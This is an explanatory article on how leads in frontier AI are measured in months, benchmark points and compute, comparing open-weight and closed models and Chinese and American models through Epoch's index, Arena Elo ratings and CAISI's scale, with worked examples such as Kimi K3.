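# Measuring leads in frontier AI by time, capability and compute

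## What it means to be ahead in AI

A lead in artificial intelligence is the gap between the most capable system at a given time and a rival's best system. The rival may be a company, a country, or a class of developers, such as those who let anyone download their models. Governments, AI companies and researchers try to measure these leads, mostly among the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They state the results in months, points on a test, or amounts of computing power.

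Three estimates published within weeks of one another in the spring of 2026 seemed to conflict. *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. At the end of May the research group Epoch AI found that the best freely downloadable models trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's own scale.

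Headlines also disagreed about whether China was keeping up with the US. Caixin Global published *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) on 14 April, while The Decoder published *China is falling behind in the AI race* after CAISI's evaluation. The disagreement continued into the autumn. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford HAI had measured 0.4 percent in February 2025. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

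### Leaders, followers and tests

Nearly all such estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be graduate-level science questions or bugs to fix in real software. Stanford HAI's percentage comes instead from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

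The frontier is the best AI capability available anywhere at a given date, counting only released models unless the text states otherwise. This restriction matters because companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems. The leader is whoever is at the frontier, and the follower is the developer, country or class of models being compared with the leader.

One common comparison is between open-weight and closed models. Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. If a developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and customers can use it only through the developer's service.

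Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing China with the United States, though the two are easily confused because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Examples include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5, which is made by the Beijing company Z.ai. But OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the Chinese model behind Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent figure, is closed. Counting a follower's closed models along with its open ones can only narrow the follower's measured gap to the leader or leave it unchanged.

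### Two rising curves

A lead in AI can be shown on a graph with dates along the bottom and ability up the side. One line tracks the best score that any of the leader's models has reached so far, and a lower line does the same for the follower. Each line stays flat until a better model comes out, then jumps, so up close it looks like a staircase. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* contains this graph for closed and open-weight models, with ECI scores on the vertical axis.

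On the graph, the horizontal distance from the follower's position today back to the leader's curve is the *time lag*, the number of months since the leader reached that level. The vertical distance from the same point up to the leader's curve is the *capability gap*, in points on whatever scale the graph uses.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another scale that combines several benchmarks. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind in time and 9 points behind in capability. Someone who heard only the first figure might think it had nearly caught up, but the 9 points would matter more to anyone who wanted the most capable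 model available.

The curves rise because developers use more computing power for training and find better methods of turning it into ability. The gap between leader and follower in these inputs is a third measure of a lead, and it can differ greatly from the gaps in time and capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two ECI points of it.

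Raw computing power is thus a poor measure of ability when methods differ. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training computation as GPT-5, yet it scored slightly lower. These numbers are rough, and Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", but an elevenfold difference leaves a lot of room for error. *Effective compute* allows a fairer comparison of inputs by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the methods used.

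### How the three verdicts fit together

Much of the spring 2026 disagreement over who was ahead disappears when one applies the different measures to the same two models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5 six days later. Stanford HAI recorded vote-based Arena scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,454 for GLM-5, a seemingly small difference of 3.4 percent. On Epoch AI's index, they score 155.3 and 146.6, nearly 9 points apart. OpenAI's o3 had already passed GLM-5's score on that index in April 2025, which puts GLM-5 about ten months behind the frontier.

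The ten-month lag is uncertain because the margins of error on these scores run to several points. GLM-5 may be as good as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and in that case the lag is six months. Even so, gaps of 3.4 percent, 9 points and six to ten months between the same two models can all be correct.

The eight-month lag that CAISI reported and the 8-point gap that Epoch found are roughly equivalent. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5. The strongest model in its comparison was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scores 158.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, so a lag of eight months over that period corresponds to a gap of about 8 points. CAISI's figure is for one Chinese model, while Epoch's is an average for open-weight models.

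Even when the units are the same, the choice of tasks can change a measured lag by months. Arena scores depend on what voters like in an answer, whereas CAISI used tasks with checkable solutions in five fields, including two non-public problem sets. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself selected, V4 Pro looked about level with American models that were only two months old.

The size of a lead also depends on which follower is measured. Epoch AI's four-month figure is for open-weight models from any developer. When Epoch compared countries instead, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which is close to CAISI's figure. The two groups therefore roughly agree when they measure the same gap in months. The percentage is the outlier, and it is hard to interpret because a percentage on a scale like the Arena's depends on the scale's arbitrary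 starting point.

### From months to points

Simple arithmetic connects the two distances on the graph. Write L(t) for the leader's score at date t and F(t) for the follower's. The time lag, τ, is the number of months for which

L(t − τ) = F(t),

because the leader stood τ months ago where the follower stands now. The capability gap is L(t) − F(t), and putting the first equation into this gives

capability gap = L(t) − L(t − τ).

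In words, the gap is the ground that the leader has covered during the last τ months. If r is the leader's average progress per month over that time, then

capability gap = r × τ,

or rate of progress times lag. The follower's own speed does not enter into it, except through its effect on the lag. Over a short period, in which the pace hardly changes, any recent estimate of r will serve. Over a longer one the pace may shift, and then r has to be the average for exactly the months that the lag covers.

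Converting a lead in time into a lead in capability, or the reverse, requires knowing how fast the leader has been improving. Suppose a leader has 100 points and has been gaining 2 points a month, while a follower has 90. The leader was at 90 five months ago, so the time lag is five months and the capability gap is 10 points. If gaining those 10 points takes ten times as much effective compute, the lead is also a factor of ten in effective compute. Had the leader been gaining 4 points a month, a 10-point gap would be a lag of two and a half months, and a five-month lag would be a gap of 20 points.

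Applying the formula to real data also shows that people define the two distances differently. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, a four-month gap should equal a little under 5 points, but Epoch reported a gap of 8.

Most of the mismatch comes from the generous rule Epoch AI used to measure the lag. It counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one once the closed model was no longer significantly better, but it calculated the gap from the plain scores. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. At 14 points a year, six months is 7 points, the bottom of Epoch's 7-to-11-point range for the gap. The rest of the mismatch could be noise, or the frontier could have moved somewhat faster in those months than its long-run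 average.

### Why people measure leads

American policy on chip exports is one reason to look at inputs such as computing power. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic made a similar case in a 2026 paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, describing computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models. The company has a commercial interest in the controls, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. Even so, governments have reason to look at inputs, because they can restrict the sale of chips but have no such direct control over a rival's benchmark scores.

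For people who plan for the dangers of AI, a lead matters because it gives the leader time to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A leader that slows down while its rivals do not will use up its lead, so the plan depends on how long the lead is. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, and Lifland concluded that an international agreement is probably necessary.

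Even an accurate lag may be the wrong number for a planner, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They point out that some of China's progress is homegrown and some derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A planner needs to know how the gap would change if the American companies slowed down. A follower that learns largely from the leader's models might slow down too, while a follower that relies on its own research would keep advancing. A lag measured while the leader was moving at full speed can't distinguish between these two cases.

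In some forecasts, one project pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch it. Forecasters call a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning its holder could dominate all rivals combined. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes this idea's influence on American policy, reports that many policymakers and think tanks believe whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do, will win the whole contest by using it for strategic gain. Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on how much ability the leader gains in those months.

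## How a lag in months is calculated

The definition L(t − τ) = F(t) requires a date when the leader had the follower's current score, but the leader's score rises in jumps that skip most values. On 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, the best American score on Epoch AI's index went from 154.2 to 155.9, so there is no exact date to match with a follower that scores 155. Analysts deal with this by matching the follower to one older model, timing how long the follower takes to reach each score, or drawing smooth lines through the steps and measuring the time between the lines.

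### Nearest match

The simplest method takes the follower's best score and finds when the leader first reached it. yaroslavvb defines the lag as D − T, where D is the release date of an open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months is the time from 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, to the middle of June.

This rule tends to make the lag too short because it can match the follower to a leading model with a higher score. It would match a follower at 155 to GPT-5.3 Codex, although a leader that improved smoothly would have passed 155 some weeks before that model came out. Matching the follower to the best model below its score makes the lag too long, because it counts from December, when the American frontier reached 154.2 with GPT-5.2 Pro. An analyst can report both figures as a range or interpolate between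 them.

Scores also carry errors of several points, so calculating a lag requires a rule for when two scores count as equal. When Epoch AI compared China with the United States, it treated models within 1 point of each other as equal. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 1 point corresponds to about 26 days.

To compare open and closed models, Epoch AI instead used a statistical test. It randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples, even if it lost in all the others.

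A lag also depends on the day it is measured. Between releases the follower's best score doesn't change, so its lag grows by one day every day, then drops when it releases a better model. Epoch AI found that China's lag had ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a better model. All of yaroslavvb's figures are measured on such release days, whereas Epoch averages over every day in its window, including the waits between releases.

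Government testers also use nearest matches. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on computer-security tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model to Opus 4.6 on security tasks but to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. GLM-5.2's nearest-match lag therefore ranges from 3.4 to almost 7 months, depending on the test.

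### Threshold clocks

For a threshold clock, the analyst sets thresholds on a benchmark, perhaps every 5 percentage points, and measures the time from when a leading model first crosses one to when a follower crosses the same one. A nearest match instead starts from the follower's score on a particular day.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and it crossed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model R1 crossed several of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025. The lag on each of these shared thresholds was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

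*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* applied this method to WeirdML, a test in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. For each level of accuracy, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open one. A single benchmark yields few levels that both kinds of model have reached, and the post acknowledges that there was very little data to extrapolate from.

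Pooling several benchmarks gives more measurements of the lag, but few benchmarks include every important model. Suppose an open model would have crossed 60 percent in March but was never tested, and the first open model recorded above 60 percent came out in June. The measured lag is then three months too long. If the missing model is closed, the measured lag is too short, because it starts from a later closed model. Analysts can discard a measurement when a missing model would probably have crossed first, though this means guessing at that model's score. A new model that crosses several thresholds at once can also cause the same catch-up to be counted repeatedly. One way to avoid this is to keep only one lag for each pair of models on each benchmark.

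The side with more models in the test is likely to have a higher top score by chance. Suppose all the models on both sides are equally able and random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score among ten models will be about 3 points too high, and the best among two about 1 point too high. On Epoch's scale, at 14 points a year, this 2-point difference would make the side with ten models appear to lead by about seven weeks. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, so this error tends to lengthen the measured lag of open models. It also affects nearest matches, because they depend on the first model to reach a score.

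### Fitted trend lines

To calculate a lag from trend lines, the analyst fits one line to all of the leader's record-setting models and another to all of the follower's. The usual method is often least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. The lag is the horizontal distance from today's point on the follower's line back to the leader's line.

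CAISI fitted such lines to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at eight months. Matching that model to GPT-5 gives almost the same lag, so the estimate is less likely to be the result of one unusual release.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis of Moonshot's model Kimi K3, favors trend lines over matching because they aren't biased toward the model above or the model below, and because they show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But if a follower speeds up, its first good model will look like an outlier from the fitted line until more arrive.

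The calculated lag also depends on the start date of the trend line. Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year comes from a fit that begins in September 2024, with the first reasoning models. In another Epoch AI fit, the frontier sped up in April 2024 and then rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. A single straight line through both periods would understate the frontier's current pace, and a slower pace converts the same gap in points into more months. A five-point gap is 4.3 months at 14 points a year, but 6 months at 10 points a year.

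The shape of the curve matters most in forecasts. The Artificial Analysis index can't go above 100, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* fitted S-shaped curves to it, and on those curves Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, which has no upper limit, the fitted trends never met. Neither forecast deserves much confidence. The shape of the curve explains only part of the difference between them, because the indexes also contain different tests.

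### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are *backward-looking*, meaning they measure the time since the leader was where the follower is today. A *forward-looking* lag is the time the follower will need to get to where the leader is today. Once the follower reaches a level the leader reached earlier, the time between the two dates is the forward-looking lag at the first date and the backward-looking lag at the second. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 were the forward-looking lag in September 2024, when OpenAI released its model, and the backward-looking lag in January 2025, when DeepSeek caught up.

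Only the backward-looking lag can be observed today, because it uses only past scores and release dates. A current forward-looking lag is a forecast, because it depends on how fast the follower will improve. In September 2024, for example, nobody knew that DeepSeek would need 4.3 months to catch up.

If the gap is G points, the leader has been gaining a points a month and the follower will gain b points a month, then

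backward-looking lag = G / a

forward-looking lag = G / b.

A follower's lag equals the time it will need to reach the leader's current score only if it improves as fast as the leader did. In the earlier example, the leader had 100 points and was gaining 2 a month, so the follower, at 90, was five months behind. The follower will need ten months to reach 100 if it gains 1 point a month, and two and a half months if it gains 4.

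AISI warned against reading its result as a forecast. GLM-5.2 had matched models from late 2025 and February 2026, but in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI could not predict from the earlier matches whether open models would repeat those jumps.

Counting only the thresholds that open models have already matched does not fully solve the problem, because it leaves out the slowest catch-ups. Suppose that closed models cross twenty thresholds in January, and that open models will match ten of them after four months and the other ten after twelve. An analyst who checks in June finds ten thresholds matched, all after four months, and ten still unmatched. Averaging only the matched ones gives a forward-looking lag of four months for January, half the true average of eight. The bias is worst for the most recent thresholds,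 since only the quickest catch-ups have had time to happen. A chart of these averages would therefore show the lag shrinking even if the true lag had stayed the same.

Analysts can avoid this bias by grouping gaps by the date on which the follower closed them. The figure for June then covers every gap that open models closed in June, whether it had lasted four months or fourteen. Figures for earlier months cover the same kind of gap, so the present lag can be compared with past ones. But the average still leaves out gaps that open models have not closed, including those for thresholds they never reach.

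### Kimi K3 by each method

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was by far the largest open-weight model yet, and it beat the newest American models on some benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gave it a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 and calculated its lag in several ways.

| Calculation | Lag in months | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Back to GPT-5.4 Pro, the next model above | 4.37 | – |
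| Back to GPT-5.3 Codex, the next model below | 5.29 | – |
| Interpolated between those two | 5.27 | – |
| Back along the two countries' trend lines | 6.08 | – |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's trend | 8.57 | 7.05–10.57 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, on Z.ai's trend | 8.83 | 6.60–12.48 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, on China's trend | 11 | 8.72–14.38 |

The first two rows are nearest matches. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro 133 days before Kimi K3 and GPT-5.3 Codex 161 days before it. The interpolated figure is close to 161 days because Kimi K3 scored only slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex.

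That small difference in score has a large effect on the calculated lag. In Epoch AI's scores from May, GPT-5.3 Codex stands at 155.9, slightly above the 155.5 of Kimi K3. On those scores, the nearest frontier model below Kimi K3 would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, and the lag would be between 5.3 and 7.1 months. Scores on the index can move by more than the gap between these two models as Epoch adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 144.6 to 146.5 between two of Epoch's tables.

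The table has no row for threshold clocks, but they can be calculated from the May scores with Moonshot as the follower. Its previous model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, so Kimi K3 stopped the clocks at 152, 153, 154 and 155 all at once. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had started the first two in November 2025, 7.9 months earlier, and they count as one because they involve the same pair of models. GPT-5.2 Pro had started the clock at 154, which ran for 7.1 months, and the clock at 155 had run since 5 February, or 5.3 months. The average of the three is 6.8 months, which is longer than the nearest-match lag because it includes the older gaps at lower scores that Kimi K3 also closed.

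The trend lines give a lag of 6.08 months, which is also above the bracket, probably because Kimi K3 was better than the trend in earlier Chinese models predicted. The same pattern is stronger on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 did better relative to American models. Its interpolated lag there was 1.5 months, and the trend lines gave 2.9. If later Chinese models stay above the old trend, the shorter figures will have been the more accurate estimates of China's lag in July.

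The forward-looking figures instead estimate when a Chinese model will reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April. They count from that launch, 100 days before Kimi K3 appeared. China's trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch but 7.7 months after Kimi K3. Moonshot's own line reaches it on 23 December 2026, 5.3 months after Kimi K3. Much of the apparent difference between a five-month lag and a lag of nine to eleven months therefore comes from the choice of starting date.

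The forecasts also conflict with each other, because each line is fitted to a different set of models. If Moonshot, a Chinese company, reaches 161 in December, then China can't first reach it in March. The company trends also give a more favorable picture of China's progress, since Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese developers and part of their recent speed may have been luck.

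The intervals in the table don't account for error in the target score. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so the target of 161 is a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 166. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would take about seven months to go from 158 to 166.

Errors in Kimi K3's own score affect the backward-looking lag in the same way. The 90 percent interval for that score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Matching the ends of this interval against the May scores and Mythos Preview gives a lag of about seven months at the bottom and about three at the top. The published bracket is less than one month wide because it reflects only the time between two OpenAI releases.

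Much of this uncertainty comes from missing test results. Before Epoch published results for Kimi K3, the only way to place it on the ECI was to convert its score on the Artificial Analysis index. That gave 158.3, which would have meant a lag of roughly three to four and a half months. Epoch's first results, including a weak one in advanced mathematics, lowered the score by almost 3 points.

AISI and CAISI had a similar difficulty when they jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an overall score for these skills based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than any other model's in the comparison.

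## What a gap in benchmark scores or rankings means

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and the same difference in percentage points can be a small improvement or a large one. Going from 50 to 60 percent cuts a model's failures by 20 percent, from 50 in every hundred tasks to 40, while going from 89 to 99 percent cuts them by about 91 percent, from 11 to 1.

The odds of success capture this difference. If p is the share of tasks that a model solves, its odds are p / (1 − p), or successes per failure. Going from 50 to 60 percent raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. Going from 89 to 99 percent raises them from about 8 to 99, a factor of twelve. The logarithm of the odds is called the *logit*:

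logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Equal steps on the log-odds scale multiply the odds by equal amounts, and the scale has no upper limit. An increase from 50 to 60 percent is a step of 0.41 on this scale, while an increase from 89 to 99 percent is a step of 2.50, about six times as large.

When models score so high that a test can no longer tell them apart, researchers call the test saturated. The scores that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include several saturated tests:

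| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79.0 | 73.5 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81.0 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | 33 | 4.4 |
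| PortBench (software) | 78.0 | 43.8 | 34.2 | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 70.5 | 32 | 38.5 | 5.1 |

The two models are 34 points apart on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in a different language, but DeepSeek would seem to have caught up if judged only on PUMaC's high-school mathematics problems. Tests that are too hard also hide gaps in capability, just as tests that are too easy do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath's very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

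The logit corrects for the ceiling, but it can't recover a difference that the test never measured. It also magnifies the effect of luck on scores near the top. SMT has 58 problems, so the 3-point gap in the table is fewer than two problems, yet it more than triples the odds. On another mathematics test, GPT-5.5 solved everything, which makes its odds infinite. The real limits of a test also may not be 0 and 100 percent. Random guessing averages 25 percent on questions with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100.

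### Elo ratings and the 2.7 percent gap

Elo ratings, which chess players have used for decades, are also a scale of log odds. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50 percent chance, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

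In March 2026 the best American model on the Arena leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556.

Leaving ties aside, voters should prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

Stanford HAI reported this as a lead of 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would give the two models 503 and 464, a lead of 8.4 percent. Adding 10,000 instead would make the lead 0.3 percent. The voters' preference would stay at 55.6 percent in both cases. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10 degrees, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

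Even if the rating scale's zero point stays the same, the percentage lead depends on which rating is used as the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models as 3.4 percent in one place and 3.3 percent in another. The first figure comes from dividing by the lower rating and the second from dividing by the higher.

Percentages of this kind are also easy to confuse with percentages that measure something else. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap between the two countries had "collapsed to 2.7%", and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The older figures were differences in benchmark scores, so the comparison cannot show a collapse. A fair comparison uses the same unit throughout. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 Arena points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 73 percent. The lead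 fell to 7 points (51 percent) in August 2024 and had grown to 49 points (57 percent) by March 2026.

Two models can differ substantially in ability and still have a win rate near 50 percent, because voters ask many questions that both can answer well. Suppose that four-fifths of the questions are easy and voters split evenly on them, while on the hard fifth they prefer the leader 78 percent of the time. The overall win rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 78 = 55.6 percent, the same as in Stanford HAI's comparison. On the hard questions alone, the leader would be 220 Elo points ahead, instead of 39 overall. Nobody can work out the true mix of questions from the overall rating, so the Arena gap is best read as a measure of what voters prefer on the questions they ask.

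### Ability, difficulty and slope

Raw benchmark scores can't simply be averaged, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. Schools face the same problem when students take different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to AI by treating each AI system as a student and each task, such as a video game, as an exam question. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so a system with an ability of 4 has an even chance of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 4. A third number, called the slope or discrimination, determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

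Epoch AI builds the ECI in this way, but from each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to single questions, which many developers don't publish. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Taking the logit of both sides makes it simpler:

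logit(expected score) = α × (C − D).

Below the ceiling, scores rise in a straight line with ability, more steeply on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI expects a model with an ability of 140 to score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ability of 150 to score 59 percent and 72 percent. A 10-point gap in ability therefore corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

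Most of this difference comes from how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale. If they range from trivial to very hard, its score rises gradually.

### How Epoch joins benchmarks together

We can compare two models that were never given the same test if other models link the tests. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50 percent on test X, so its ability equals the difficulty of X. A newer model scores 88 percent on X, which puts it 20 points above the old one. It scores only 27 percent on a harder test, Y, so the difficulty of Y is 10 points above the newer model's ability. The latest model was not tested on X but scores 73 percent on Y, which puts it 10 points above Y. The three steps add up to a lead of about 40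 points for the latest model over the old one.

Real results are noisy, and the chains of overlapping tests do not agree perfectly. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. The table in the original study by Ho and colleagues covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but held only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the frontier's steady rise on the index comes from the scores themselves.

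Benchmark scores don't determine where zero falls on the ECI scale or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the distance between them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a "6 percent" lead means as little on the ECI as it does on the Arena.

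Epoch AI gives the two anchor models no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other model gets a 90 percent interval for its position relative to them. In a mid-2026 table, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2, and GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, with an interval from 149.0 to 159.7. Epoch AI calculated that table by an older method, which also gave an interval to GPT-5, one of the anchors.

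These intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't make it plausible that the two models are equal, because part of the error is common to both. For instance, if new results stretched the upper end of the scale, both models would move up together and their order would stay the same. The resampling Epoch AI used for open and closed models captures the uncertainty of the difference between scores, which is the uncertainty that matters for a lead.

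A combined score also needs to draw on enough informative tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, where a benchmark can still distinguish it from models of similar ability.

### Odds on CAISI's scale

CAISI's scale looks like an Elo rating, but it rates models against tasks instead of against other models. It uses the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, with the same slope for all tasks. Because the slope is the same, a 200-point lead multiplies the odds of solving any task by about three, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field.

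GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it 7 percent of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it 99 percent of the time, the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 88 percent. How much the gap matters to a user therefore depends heavily on how hard the user's tasks are.

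A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The Decoder confused odds with probability when it described this as "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task", which would give a model that already solves half of its tasks a success rate of 500 percent. Multiplying the odds by ten raises that model's success rate from 50 to 91 percent. The difference is small on very hard tasks, where tenfold odds raise a 1 percent success rate to about 9 percent and a tenfold probability would raise it to 10.

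The factor of 14 is larger than any ratio of odds in the earlier table, where the highest is 5.1, probably because the table compares averages over tasks of very different difficulty. For example, if GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the easy half of a test and 50 percent of the hard half, its total is 74.5 percent. With odds 14 times lower on every task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 88 percent of the easy half and 7 percent of the hard half, for a total of 47 percent. The ratio of odds between those totals is only 3.3.

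The ECI describes performance on whole benchmarks, so its gaps correspond to the smaller odds ratios. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost 9 ECI points apart. A gap of that size doubles the odds on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and multiplies them by six or seven on one with ARC-AGI's slope. A 9-point gap on the ECI can therefore represent much the same difference as a 460-point gap on CAISI's scale.

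### Why Kimi K3 came out closer on one index

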